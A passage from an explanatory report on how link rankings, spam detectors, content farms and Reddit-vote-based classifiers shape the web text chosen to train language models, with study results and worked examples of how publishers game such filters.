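The order was much the same on ClueWeb09, with two spam domains in the supporters ranking. TrustRank, with an automatically chosen trusted list, did better than PageRank but worse than the supporters score.

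PageRank's poor result probably has to do with parked domains, which are registered addresses that contain only advertising links. A parked domain with only a few links passes a large share of its PageRank through each of them. The spam at the top of the PageRank list included a company that promoted parked domains. In-degree gives every linking domain the same weight, however few links it has.

But a network of interlinked domains can inflate in-degree. The news operation worldnews.com had spread its content over hundreds of domains that nearly all linked to one another, which gave each of them hundreds of incoming links. The supporters score did not count these links, because it counts only domains exactly two links away and these were one link apart. According to Cui and colleagues, an owner would need millions of registered domains to compete with reputable sites on this score.

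The study did not test harmonic centrality, but it gives Common Crawl's choice some indirect support. Harmonic centrality resembles the supporters score more than in-degree, and unlike PageRank, it doesn't divide a site's influence among its links. In the example above, direct links contribute one point to the new site's score, and sites two and three links away contribute the rest.

It offers less guidance on training text. The team counted a domain as spam if it tried to install malicious software or existed mainly to earn money from clicks, a decision they admit was subjective. They didn't judge the writing. The worldnews.com pages, for instance, led to genuine news articles.

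### Spam detection with graph embeddings

Common Crawl has since tried a different way of using links to find spam, based on embeddings. An embedding represents each item as a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026), released in September, gives 128 numbers for each of 52.9 million hosts, learned entirely from links.

The program started with random numbers for every host. It then repeatedly took one real link and 50 random pairs of hosts, and adjusted the numbers so that the real link scored higher than the random pairs. Hosts that link to each other or share many neighbours ended up with similar numbers. Tightly connected spam networks therefore formed dense clusters, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

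Anti-TrustRank, by contrast, follows links back from known spam. Common Crawl found almost no correlation between Anti-TrustRank's spam scores and those from the embeddings. The embeddings did especially well on hard cases where Anti-TrustRank fails, but Anti-TrustRank ranked the easy majority of hosts better. Since the two methods make different mistakes, using both should catch more spam than either alone. The announcement gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much more.

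The embeddings also have two limitations for corpus builders. They ignore the direction of links, so a site that spammers link to looks the same as one that links to spammers. This puts honest sites at risk when farms link to them as camouflage. The embeddings also leave out every host with fewer than eight links, which removes 81% of the 279.4 million hosts in the graph, probably including the bicycle hobbyist's site.

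### Marketers start to watch the ranking

For most of its history, few people wanted to influence Common Crawl's ranking. By January 2026, search marketers were tracking harmonic centrality in the hope of getting their clients into training data, according to *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026). Burns works both for Common Crawl and in search marketing at the software company Intuit.

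The consultant Metehan Yesilyurt built a free tool that shows the rank of about 18 million domains over five periods from 2023 to 2025. Marketers use it to compare clients with competitors and to see whether new links have raised a client's rank. Burns advises them to also judge possible link sources by their position in the web's core, since one link from there could do more than dozens from isolated sites. The worked example above supports this claim. Burns doesn't report that anyone has bought links for this purpose, but a buyer could use his advice to choose them.

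The marketers' theory combines three claims that each need separate evidence: a higher rank leads to more frequent crawling, more frequent crawling puts more of a site's pages into training data, and having more pages there makes chatbots mention the site more often.

Common Crawl's own description of its crawler supports the claim about crawling. However, Ostendorff found that the crawler had already fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts. A better rank can't add many more pages from those hosts to the crawl, though it might bring the crawler back more often.

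The claim about training data is weaker, because filtering and deduplication may reduce ten captures of the same page to one document in the corpus, or to none.

The evidence that a site's rank affects chatbots is only correlational. Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia have some of the highest ranks and are also among the sites that chatbots cite most. But Facebook blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages, as Baack points out, so frequent crawling is unlikely to explain its citations. The fame of these sites could produce both the links and the citations.

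Burns also describes an analysis by Brie Moreau, another marketer, of more than two million chatbot citations. A page in first place on Google had a 46% to 48% chance of being cited, compared with about 37% in second place and 19% to 20% in tenth. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers would produce this pattern whatever its training data contained. Burns calls heavy representation in training data only a possible contributor and considers genuine authority the likely main cause.

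A proper test would give a random half of a group of similar sites links from central sites. Common Crawl's public index would show whether the crawler then fetched more of their pages. Testing the rest of the theory would require training one model on each version of the crawl and comparing how often the models mentioned the sites without searching the web. None of the work that Burns describes did this.

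### Whether well-linked pages train better models

The poor result for well-linked pages mentioned earlier came from a larger 2024 test in *DataComp-LM*. The researchers sorted their cleaned web pages into five bands by Common Crawl's PageRank for each page's host. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each band and another on pages from the whole pool, using 28.8 billion tokens each time. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, and 0 is the level of guessing.

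| Training pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Top fifth by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second fifth | 27.3 |
| Middle fifth | 26.6 |
| Fourth fifth | 26.3 |
| Bottom fifth | 27.1 |
| Whole pool, unsorted | 27.8 |

The best-linked pages gave the worst model, and the bottom fifth came close to the best band. If PageRank predicted training value, the scores would fall steadily from top to bottom. The gaps between bands are small, and some may be chance. The unsorted pages score 27.8 in this comparison but 27.5 in the paper's main comparison of filters, so a few tenths of a point probably don't mean much. Still, the lack of a steady trend is hard to reconcile with links being a good sign of quality.

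Common Crawl had already used link scores to choose these pages, so sites with hardly any links were mostly missing from all five bands. The test therefore shows that sorting crawled pages by links again doesn't help, but not whether links were useful in choosing what to crawl.

*Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated crawlers on ClueWeb22-A, a snapshot of 900 million English pages and the links between them. Each crawler started with 10,000 random pages and put the pages they linked to on a waiting list. It then repeatedly took the 10,000 highest-ranked pages from the list and added the pages they linked to, until it had collected 20 million pages. The crawlers differed only in how they ranked pages. One ranked them by number of incoming links, one at random, and one by scores from the *DataComp-LM* text classifier.

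The team trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection. For comparison, they trained another model on pages the classifier had picked from the whole snapshot, and expressed every result as a percentage of that model's score.

| Order of crawling | 20 million pages, all used | 40 million pages, best 20 million used |
|---|---|---|
| Most links first | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Random | 78.1% | 87.7% |
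| Highest classifier score first | 95.3% | not tested |

Crawling by links gave worse results than crawling at random, by 8.6 points when the model trained on every crawled page and by 4.4 points when a classifier selected the better half of a larger crawl. A good filter can therefore make up for some of the loss from a poor crawl, but the crawler has to fetch twice as many pages.

The team estimates that a crawler that follows link counts would need 96 million pages to match the classifier's 20 million. Their headline figure, that the classifier needs only 21% as many pages, comes from this estimate. But a crawler has to fetch a page before a classifier can score its text, and counting every page fetched for scoring raises the figure to 48%.

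The experiment has other weaknesses. The team trained each model only once and counted links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl computes harmonic centrality for whole sites. The same classifier also guided the crawl and chose the comparison model's pages, which makes the 95.3% result less impressive. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between link-based and random crawling when the model trained on everything each crawler collected.

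Ostendorff studied Common Crawl's actual fetches rather than a simulation. Across 5.7 million hosts in one 2024 crawl, he compared the share of each host's known pages that the crawler had fetched with the share of those fetched pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, and also slightly negative in five other crawls. He estimates that the 2024 crawl left 58 million good pages unfetched, many of them at national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

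### Explaining the weak results

Spam is an obvious possible explanation, but there may be too little of it. In Nagel's figures, recognised spam made up 1.6% of crawled pages. If all of it had been in the top fifth by PageRank, it would have made up about 8% of that band, and rule-based filters would then have removed some of it before training. Unrecognised spam or differences between crawls could raise the figure. Removing known spam domains and training on the five bands again could settle much of this, but no one has published such a test.

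Another possibility is that sorting by links removes variety. In the *DataComp-LM* test, the unsorted pool did better than any of its parts, as one would expect if a model learns different things from well-linked and obscure sites. In Ostendorff's simulated crawls, visiting the most central hosts first also reduced variety. The pages came from 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk), compared with 422 in a random crawl.

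Badoni and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation. They compared models trained on central sites with models trained on peripheral ones, using two measures of centrality. For both measures, training on peripheral sites raised scores on science and factual knowledge by more than a point over random selection, while training on central sites made little difference. On reading comprehension, one set of central sites lowered the score by 2.4 points. This fits their overall finding that an equal mixture of central and peripheral sites did best.

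But variety can't be the whole explanation, because a random sample also contains both kinds of site, along with everything in between, and it did worse than the mixture. The team tried ten combinations of measure and proportion, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. With a smaller model, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points.

The remaining explanation is that sites mostly gain links for reasons other than good writing. Common Crawl's first graph counted every kind of link, including those that only load a font or software. The leading domains in the study by Cui and colleagues included Adobe, a visitor counter called StatCounter, and a Chinese government site where website owners register. Site owners link to services like these because they use them or are required to link to them. LinkedIn and YouTube also rank near the top, and much of what a crawler gets from them is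 profiles, titles and comments.

Links contain some information about quality. Among English-language hosts, Ostendorff found a weak correlation of 0.24 between harmonic centrality and scores for educational value, the strongest result for any of the 12 classifiers he tried. He also found that only about half of the variation in page scores is between hosts. The rest is between pages on the same host, which a ranking of whole sites cannot capture.

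He suggests that mixing languages hides part of the connection. The *DataComp-LM* classifier was trained on English text and gives non-English sites oddly high scores, with a median of 0.29 compared with 0.0005 for English sites. Its scores fell slightly as centrality rose when he put all languages together, but rose slightly among English sites alone. This helps to explain some of the negative correlations, but not why the models performed poorly, because Yu and colleagues crawled only English pages and the PageRank test measured model performance without using the classifier.

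Taken together, the evidence favours lost variety and links made for other reasons over spam.

Links can still help a crawler find pages, even if they are a poor way to judge them. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high classifier scores tend to link to each other, so their crawler could find many of them by following links. Ostendorff proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each site, score their text, and fetch the rest only if the scores are good. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as visiting every site to the same depth. Going deeper into central sites barely helped. He tested the method only on pages that Common Crawl had already collected, from sites whose owners had no reason to tailor their pages to it. If a real crawler adopted it, a spammer would no longer need a link from a central site to get a whole site fetched, only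 pages that score well on a classifier anyone can download.

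## Content farms and search engine spam detectors

Publishers were writing pages to suit automatic search rankings long before anyone filtered text for language models. The most productive of them was Demand Media, a Californian company that owned the how-to site eHow. It paid freelancers to write short articles on whatever people were searching for, and earned money from the advertisements around them. In December 2009 the technology writer Richard MacManus published an article about such companies titled "Content Farms: Why Media, Blogs & Google Should be Worried". According to Poynter (2010), Demand Media had been doing very well until it acquired the label "content farm".

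### Articles chosen by formula

Demand Media often used a formula to choose its topics. According to a Wired article quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, the formula started with what people were searching for. The company bought this data in bulk from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms, and added its own traffic logs. WNYC Studios explained, in a programme with the article's writer, that the formula then selected popular searches that advertisers were paying to appear beside. MediaShift (2010) reported that the company's chief executive found assignments chosen this way could bring in 4.9 times as much revenue as editors' ideas.

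By January 2011, 13,000 freelancers were producing more than 5,000 articles and videos a day. RealClearMarkets (2011) reported that they earned about $15 for an article of a few hundred words, and that specialists engineered the content to appear at the top of search results for a vast number of queries. A contributor to the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010) compared the work to a job at McDonald's but also found it "weirdly addictive".

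A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review got a job at the company a day after sending in a writing sample. The writer found in a company filing that each dollar spent on text in the third quarter of 2008 was likely to return $1.58, so a $15 article would bring in about $24. The company as a whole still lost $22 million in 2009.

### What Panda changed

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push down low-quality sites, an update later called Panda, and it made another major change in April. The two changes cut eHow's visits from search engines by about 20% and its total page views by 12%, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost*.

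A loss of that size wouldn't have made the articles unprofitable. If income falls in line with page views, 12% fewer views would reduce the return on each dollar from $1.58 to $1.39. Google would have had to cut income by 37% before the company lost money on a typical article. This is only a rough guide, because the $1.58 was a projection for articles from 2008.

Demand Media changed its approach anyway. It recruited feature writers at up to $350 a story and cut the number of assignments, which had once reached 150,000 on a single day. Fortune (2011) reported in November that third-quarter revenue had risen from $65 million to $78 million in a year, but the shares had lost nearly 69% since they began trading in January. The revenue figure includes business other than articles, so it doesn't show that the articles had recovered.

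Panda changed where the $15 articles ranked but left them on the web, so a crawler that follows links could still collect them as training text. Nobody in these accounts checked how many ended up in a corpus.

### Recognising spam from its text

A corpus builder can't see Google's judgments of a site and has to work from the pages. Researchers at Microsoft began developing ways to do this in the early 2000s. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004), in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, looked for statistical outliers among pages. They found that spam sites tended to have long names full of dashes, dots and digits, pages that nearly all had the same number of words, and text that changed a lot between visits. BeSoft Solutions' *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011) summarises one of their samples, in which 61 of 751 pages (8.1%) were spam.

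Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, turned to the words themselves. They took 17,168 English pages at random from an August 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and judged each by hand. They labelled 2,364 of them (13.8%) as spam, although the crawler had already screened some spam out. They then measured how the share of spam varied with simple features of the page:

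| Feature | Typical page | Where spam was common |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 281 | Longer pages, but below half at almost every length |
| Words in the title | 5 | More than half of pages with 24 or more |
| Average word length | 5 letters | Half of pages at 8 letters, all at 10 |
| Compression ratio | 2.1 | 70% of pages at 4 or more |
| Share of the page made up of the 200 commonest words | 38% | Pages with a low share |
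| Share of the 500 commonest words that appear on the page | 13% | Pages with 75% or more |

The compression ratio is the size of a page divided by its size after a standard program has compressed it. The program replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a page that contains the same passage ten times shrinks more than an ordinary page.

Two features are based on common words. The first is the share of a page's words that are common ones like "the" and "of", which is high in ordinary English and low in text drawn at random from a dictionary. A spammer could raise that share by adding "the" a few hundred times, so the team also measured how many of the different common words appear on the page. A page consisting only of the word "a" would score 100% on the first measure and 0.2% on the second.

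Another feature tests whether the phrases on a page are plausible. The program splits the page into overlapping runs of three words. For each run *i*, it looks up *P*(*i*), the share of all three-word runs in the collection that are identical to it. The score of a page with *k* runs is

−(1/*k*) × Σ log *P*(*i*)

Pages of random words score high because they contain rare word sequences, while pages that repeat stock phrases many times score low. Spam was more common among pages with scores at either extreme.

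None of these features detects spam well enough alone, so the team trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, on all of them. They also included eight features from the 2004 paper and 20 that recorded whether phrases such as "privacy policy" appeared. They got the best results by training ten trees in turn, each trained with more emphasis on the pages that earlier trees had misjudged, and combining their predictions by vote. Recall is the share of spam that a method finds, and precision is the share of flagged pages that are spam.

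| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio alone | 27.9% | About 64% |
| One tree, all features | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Ten trees voting | 86.2% | 91.1% |

The ten trees would have worked well as a quality filter on this sample. They would have kept 13.8% of the spam and 98.7% of the other pages, reducing spam from 13.8% of the sample to 2.2% of the pages kept.

The features would probably not have caught Demand Media, though, because they pick up text generated by a program or stuffed with keywords. A freelancer's article on eHow has ordinary words in an ordinary order and is about as long as the typical page.

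Programs can also produce text that passes some of these tests. In *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (2005), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork described a large number of spam pages, hosted on a handful of servers, that a program had stitched together from well-formed German sentences. A test of phrases would find little wrong with these pages except where the sentences joined, so the team looked for phrases that recurred on many different pages. Ntoulas and colleagues also expected to have to keep adapting, but argued that a detector doesn't need to be perfect as long as it makes spam more expensive than genuine content. A detector might have to raise costs a lot to do that to Demand Media, which has a 37% margin and pays only $15 an article.

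### Spam scores for half a billion pages

Judging thousands of pages by hand is slow, so several researchers looked for faster ways to label spam. For *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus*, Webb, Caverlee and Pu (2006) collected nearly 350,000 pages by following the links in 1.4 million spam emails. Yahoo's home page turned up 4,663 times, because spammers had disguised their links as Yahoo addresses and those links no longer worked. The team had to remove such pages before it could use the collection.

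Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, gave a spam score to all 503.9 million English pages in ClueWeb09, the academic crawl from early 2009. Their early results at TREC, an annual evaluation of search methods run by the American standards agency NIST, had been terrible. One group on the team checked 756 pages from its top results and found that 81% were spam.

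The classifier reads up to 35,000 bytes of a page, including the HTML, and records which overlapping four-character sequences occur. For example, the word "bicycle" contains "bicy", "icyc", "cycl" and "ycle". Every sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of the weights of the sequences it contains. During training, the program converts each example's score into a probability of spam and subtracts that from the correct answer (1 for spam, 0 otherwise). It then adds 0.002 times the difference to the weight of every sequence on the page. An ordinary computer decompressed and scored the whole English collection in about 48 hours.

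The team trained this classifier on three different sets of examples:

- one page from each of 8,241 labelled hosts in WEBSPAM-UK2006, the collection of British sites described earlier;
- the top ten results for each of the 1,000 most popular searches of 2008, which the team labelled as spam without looking at them, and 10,000 pages listed in the Open Directory, which it labelled as good;
- the 756 pages it had checked by hand, which took 2 hours and 20 minutes.

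The team used popular searches to collect spam. It reasoned that spammers would target terms like "britney spears", the most popular search on the list, so the team's own basic search engine would return almost nothing but spam for them. The team's classifier, which used the Open Directory as its reference set, has much the same design as the quality classifiers that corpus builders now use.

The team tested each version on pages that a separate group had labelled. They measured the probability that a random spam page gets a worse score than a random ordinary page, where random guessing would score 0.5. The British examples scored 0.94, the hand-checked pages 0.92 and the automatic labels 0.88. An average of all three versions scored 0.95. The British labels worked well although they were three years old and came from a different part of the web, so labels of this kind can stay useful for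 at least a few years.

Removing spam greatly improved the search results. Across the 37 TREC entries that searched the large English collection, removing the 70% of pages with the worst scores raised the average number of relevant pages in the top ten from 2.5 to 4.2. Removing pages at random had almost no effect. The team's own basic search engine rose from 0.8 relevant pages, the worst result of all, to 4.4, better than any entry without the filter. An entry that returned only Wikipedia articles did not improve. In a collection of 50 million pages with less spam, removing half the pages raised the average less, from about 3.7 to 4.6. The filtered figures are estimates, because TREC's assessors had not judged every page that moved up.

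Other researchers adopted the scores. *A Deep Relevance Matching Model for Ad-hoc Retrieval* (2017), for example, used them to filter ClueWeb09 pages at the 60th percentile before testing a new search method.

As with TrustRank, a good result for search doesn't carry over directly to training text. The best setting removed about 350 million pages, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them were useful. Cormack and colleagues also defined spam broadly, as any page unlikely to be relevant to a reasonable query. They acknowledged that the classifier might have learned some other aspect of quality and saw no harm in that. But it could harm a training corpus if the classifier has learned to prefer established sites of the kind that volunteers add to a directory.

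### A year of product reviews

Search engines kept improving their filters over the next decade, and publishers kept adapting. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), a German team led by Janek Bevendorff measured the result for product reviews, where a high rank is worth a lot of money. Many review sites use affiliate marketing, earning a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something.

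Researchers ran 7,392 product-review searches once a week for a year and compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* reports that higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimised for search engines, carried more affiliate marketing and showed signs of lower text quality. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate marketing, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did.

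This doesn't prove that optimisation makes writing worse. A publisher who earns a commission on every sale has reason to spend money on optimisation rather than writing, which could produce the same pattern. Either way, a corpus builder who chose product reviews by search rank would collect far more affiliate pages than a random sample would, and probably worse prose.

According to Fast Company's *Is Google getting worse?*, the researchers found that Google's updates had "a temporary positive effect" before spam sites found new ways to climb the rankings. An extract on Slashdot describes review spam repeatedly entering and leaving the results. Neither account covers how long an update's benefit lasted. Google replied that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and missed the overall quality of its results. The researchers agreed that Google usually did better than the other two search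 engines.

Google also seems to have issued fewer updates since. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search marketing at the Telegraph, counts seven updates in 2024, lasting almost 130 days in total, and four in 2025, lasting about 70. He concludes that Google is investing less in ordinary search, though the number of updates is weak evidence of this.

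### How people respond to a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard theory of this kind of adaptation. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children based on the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

In the formal version, someone publishes a rule *f* that gives +1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. A person with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*), and picks the *y* that maximises

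*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so no one will spend more than that, just as the vote buyers earlier would not spend more than admission was worth. But people can now change any feature that the rule rewards, and they choose the cheapest change that works. A filter that accepted pages with either 1,000 words or 100 genuine links would therefore, in effect, test content farms only on word count, because words are cheaper than links.

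Hardt and colleagues show that a good rule is easy to compute if every set of features has its own price and changing from one set to another costs the difference. The best rule then accepts anything whose features meet a minimum price, set high enough to allow for gaming. With more complicated costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers the more modest goal of finding a locally optimal rule.

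They tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assumed that changing the number of words or capital letters was a small burden for a spammer. Gaining followers was ten times the burden, and so was removing a web address or phone number, because a spam message without contact details earns nothing. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers could change their messages only a little, and even when its estimates of these burdens were partly wrong. But the spammers' responses were calculated from the model, and real spammers might have responded differently.

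The older detectors can be judged by how hard their features are for spammers to change. Word counts, compression ratios and the share of common words are easy to change. A content farm would find it hardest to give up whatever earns it money, such as advertisements and affiliate links. Corpus builders usually delete most of these when they extract the main text, before the quality classifier runs, but Cormack and colleagues left them in. A corpus builder could do the same by scoring the original HTML and extracting the text afterwards, though spammers could still rewrite everything else.

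### Secret and public filters

An obvious response to gaming is to keep the rule secret, as Google argued in the American government's antitrust case over its search monopoly. The court had ordered Google to give competitors information about its search index, along with some user data, according to a memorandum published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). Search Engine Roundtable reported that court documents list spam scores and popularity among the data stored for each page, but warned that Google may not use all of it in search today.

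Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, objected in a sworn statement that stopping spam would become difficult if spammers got hold of the signals that identify spam pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *User Data Is Important In Google Search, Per Liz Reid's DOJ Filing*. The plaintiffs had argued in an earlier filing, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, that sharing index data carried no undue risk of reverse engineering. Google then asked an appeals court to overturn the remedies completely, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*.

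Google had a commercial reason to resist sharing, but its argument is sound, if incomplete. A spammer who knows the score of every page can work out which changes matter and stop paying for the others. But secrecy had not stopped spammers before. Demand Media and the affiliate sites both did well under a secret ranking, because anyone can publish a page and see where it ranks. Hardt and colleagues argue more generally that rules leak and that outsiders can learn them by watching who passes.

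Secrecy can even make a rule less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra errors that a rule designed to allow for gaming makes when people have to guess it. In the earlier example, votes cost 50 cents, admission is worth $5 and the corpus builder has raised the threshold from 10 to 19 to allow for purchases. If the builder publishes the threshold, every page with at least 10 honest votes can get in. If the builder keeps it secret and everyone guesses 18, owners buy only enough votes to reach 18, so every page with 10 to 18 honest votes fails. The guessed and true thresholds disagree only about pages with exactly 18 votes, but the mistake shuts out pages with nine different vote counts. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can add many errors and that it most affects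 people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. The price of opacity can also be negative, which means that secrecy reduces errors.

Keeping the filtering rule secret may well help with training text. The argument against secrecy depends on deserving people trying to game a rule they can't see and falling short. Hobbyists don't buy votes, so a corpus builder could keep the threshold at 10 votes without telling anyone. Vote buyers who guessed too low would waste their money, and the hobbyists would get in as before.

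Corpus builders also have an advantage over search engines because a content farm can't easily tell whether its pages got past the filter. It can check its Google rank every day, but it may wait months to learn whether a page entered a corpus, and it may never find out if the corpus is private. Builders of open corpora give up this advantage by publishing their rules and thresholds, and often the classifier itself, so a farm could score a draft on its own computer and rewrite it until it passed. None of the studies described so far found a farm doing this.

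The benefits of openness are easier to document. Because a standard filtering rule was public, Li and colleagues could discover that it was throwing away mathematics. Ostendorff could run the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which let him show that it gives oddly high scores to non-English sites. Outsiders could not have found either fault in a secret filter. In the 2000s, the organisers of AIRWeb, a workshop on web spam, were asking whether open algorithms could succeed against adversaries.

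Timing removes some of the conflict. In the theory, the rule comes first and people respond to it, but a corpus builder who filters an archived crawl chooses the rule after the pages exist. No one can rewrite a page that Common Crawl saved in 2023, so publishing the filter afterwards does no damage to that corpus. The risk begins when other builders apply the same filter to later crawls, as they tend to do with a classifier that has worked well, because farms have had time to write pages that pass it.

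## Reddit votes and the classifiers trained on them

*DataComp-LM* trained its widely reused classifier partly on examples of good text from Reddit, a site where members vote posts and comments up or down. Earlier classifiers also drew on Reddit. In each case, a small number of votes determines which documents serve as examples, and the classifier then scores billions of pages that nobody has voted on.

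### WebText and the three-karma rule

OpenAI started the practice with WebText, the corpus it built in 2019 for GPT-2. It collected pages linked on Reddit with at least three karma, which left about eight million pages after cleaning. OpenAI took karma as a hint that other users had found a page interesting, educational or just funny, so it did not assume that every vote reflected quality.

Three karma is a low threshold. Reddit counts the author's own vote, so a new post starts at 1 and two more accounts can take it to three. A page with 30,000 karma was treated the same as a page with three. Anyone could also exclude a page with exactly three karma by downvoting it once.

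The research group EleutherAI later built an open successor, OpenWebText2. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) describes it as using net upvotes as a stand-in for a link's quality. OpenWebText2 added up the scores of all posts that shared a link and required a total of three. This helps good pages that several people posted but few noticed. It also means that one person could have got a page in by posting it three times, with no votes from anyone else.

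### GPT-3's randomised cut-off

GPT-3 needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to tell WebText and other curated sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier gives every page a score *s* between 0 and 1. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, the program then draws a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones. It keeps the page if the number is greater than 1 − *s*. The chance of keeping a page is therefore

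1 / (2 − *s*)ᵅ

where a higher α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI set α to 9, so that it would keep mostly high-scoring pages along with a few that looked unlike the examples. *The Pile* used the same method with α set to 3 and a classifier trained on OpenWebText2.

| Page's score | Chance of being kept, GPT-3 | Chance of being kept, *The Pile* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
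| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

A filter like this has no threshold for a spammer to aim at, and over most of the range a small change in score has only a small effect on a page's chance of being kept. This is similar to what Frankel and Kartik advise, which is to respond less sharply to data that people can manipulate. But GPT-3's version is still steep near the top, where raising a score from 0.9 to 1 more than doubles that chance.

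OpenWebText2 made up 10% of the text in *The Pile*, and Common Crawl pages chosen with the help of a classifier trained on OpenWebText2 made up another 18%. Reddit votes thus influenced the selection of more than a quarter of the corpus, although most of those pages did not need votes themselves to be included.

Gao (2021) tested how strict such a filter should be in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*. He trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text, filtered at six levels of strictness (α from 1 to 8). Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. GPT-3's filter, which discarded about 98.7% of pages, was stricter than any of these.

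Gao suspected that the classifier scored pages highly for resembling OpenWebText2, so he trained a second classifier to recognise text that resembled books. If the filter favoured good writing in general, the share of book-like text should have risen as the filter got stricter. Instead, it stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Abstracts of medical papers showed a similar pattern. Gao attributed this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. His result concerns the predictive value of votes, whether or not anyone bought them. His experiment couldn't separate bought votes from honest ones.

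### What *DataComp-LM* changed

*DataComp-LM* takes its examples from what people write on Reddit, whereas WebText uses the pages they link to. Half of the reference set comes from Explain Like I'm Five, where the top-voted answer to a question needs a score of at least 5 to be included. Someone buying votes would have to outvote hundreds of readers on a busy question, but on a quiet one the author's own vote and four others could be enough.

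The resulting filter beat every alternative in the paper's main comparison. A model trained on the pages it chose scored 30.2, compared with 29.2 for the next best filter, which used a small language model's confidence in each page, and 27.5 with no further filtering. (Choosing pages by PageRank, as described earlier, gave the worst result of all.)

The team then kept the method fixed and changed the reference set, this time with a model of about seven billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

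| Reference set | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions and top-voted answers | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Reddit votes determined which documents went into OpenWebText2, the worst reference set, and into half of the best one, so votes alone can't explain the difference between them. The kind of text may matter more. OpenWebText2 contains whatever people link to, including news and jokes, while the best set consists entirely of questions or instructions with answers. Half of the best set is synthetic and has no votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

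Stricter filtering helped here, unlike in Gao's experiment. Keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

Other developers have reused both the classifier and its examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) used the classifier alongside one of its own, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the same classifier also filtered the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists the forum's answers among the examples for a new classifier. An error in the original reference set can therefore spread to corpora whose builders never looked at Reddit scores.

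### How a bought vote admits other pages

A purchased vote can put one document into the reference set, and the classifier then favours every page that resembles it. The size of the effect depends on how common such pages are on the web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

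where *p*_ref is how often documents like *x* occur in the reference set and *p*_web is how often they occur among ordinary pages. A document scores well if it is much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if it is rare in both.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier learns from a reference set of 200,000 good examples and from 200,000 random web pages, and that one web page in 1,000 is a blender review. The random pages then include 200 blender reviews. Honest voters have put 20 into the reference set, so a blender review scores 20/220, or 0.09. A manufacturer now buys votes to get more reviews into the reference set, each replacing another document.

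| Bought reviews | Share of the reference set | Score of any blender review | Kept with a fixed cut-off of 0.5 | Kept with GPT-3's random cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.09 | None | 0.3% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 0.23 | None | 0.6% |
| 180 | 0.09% | 0.50 | All | 2.6% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 0.80 | All | 20% |

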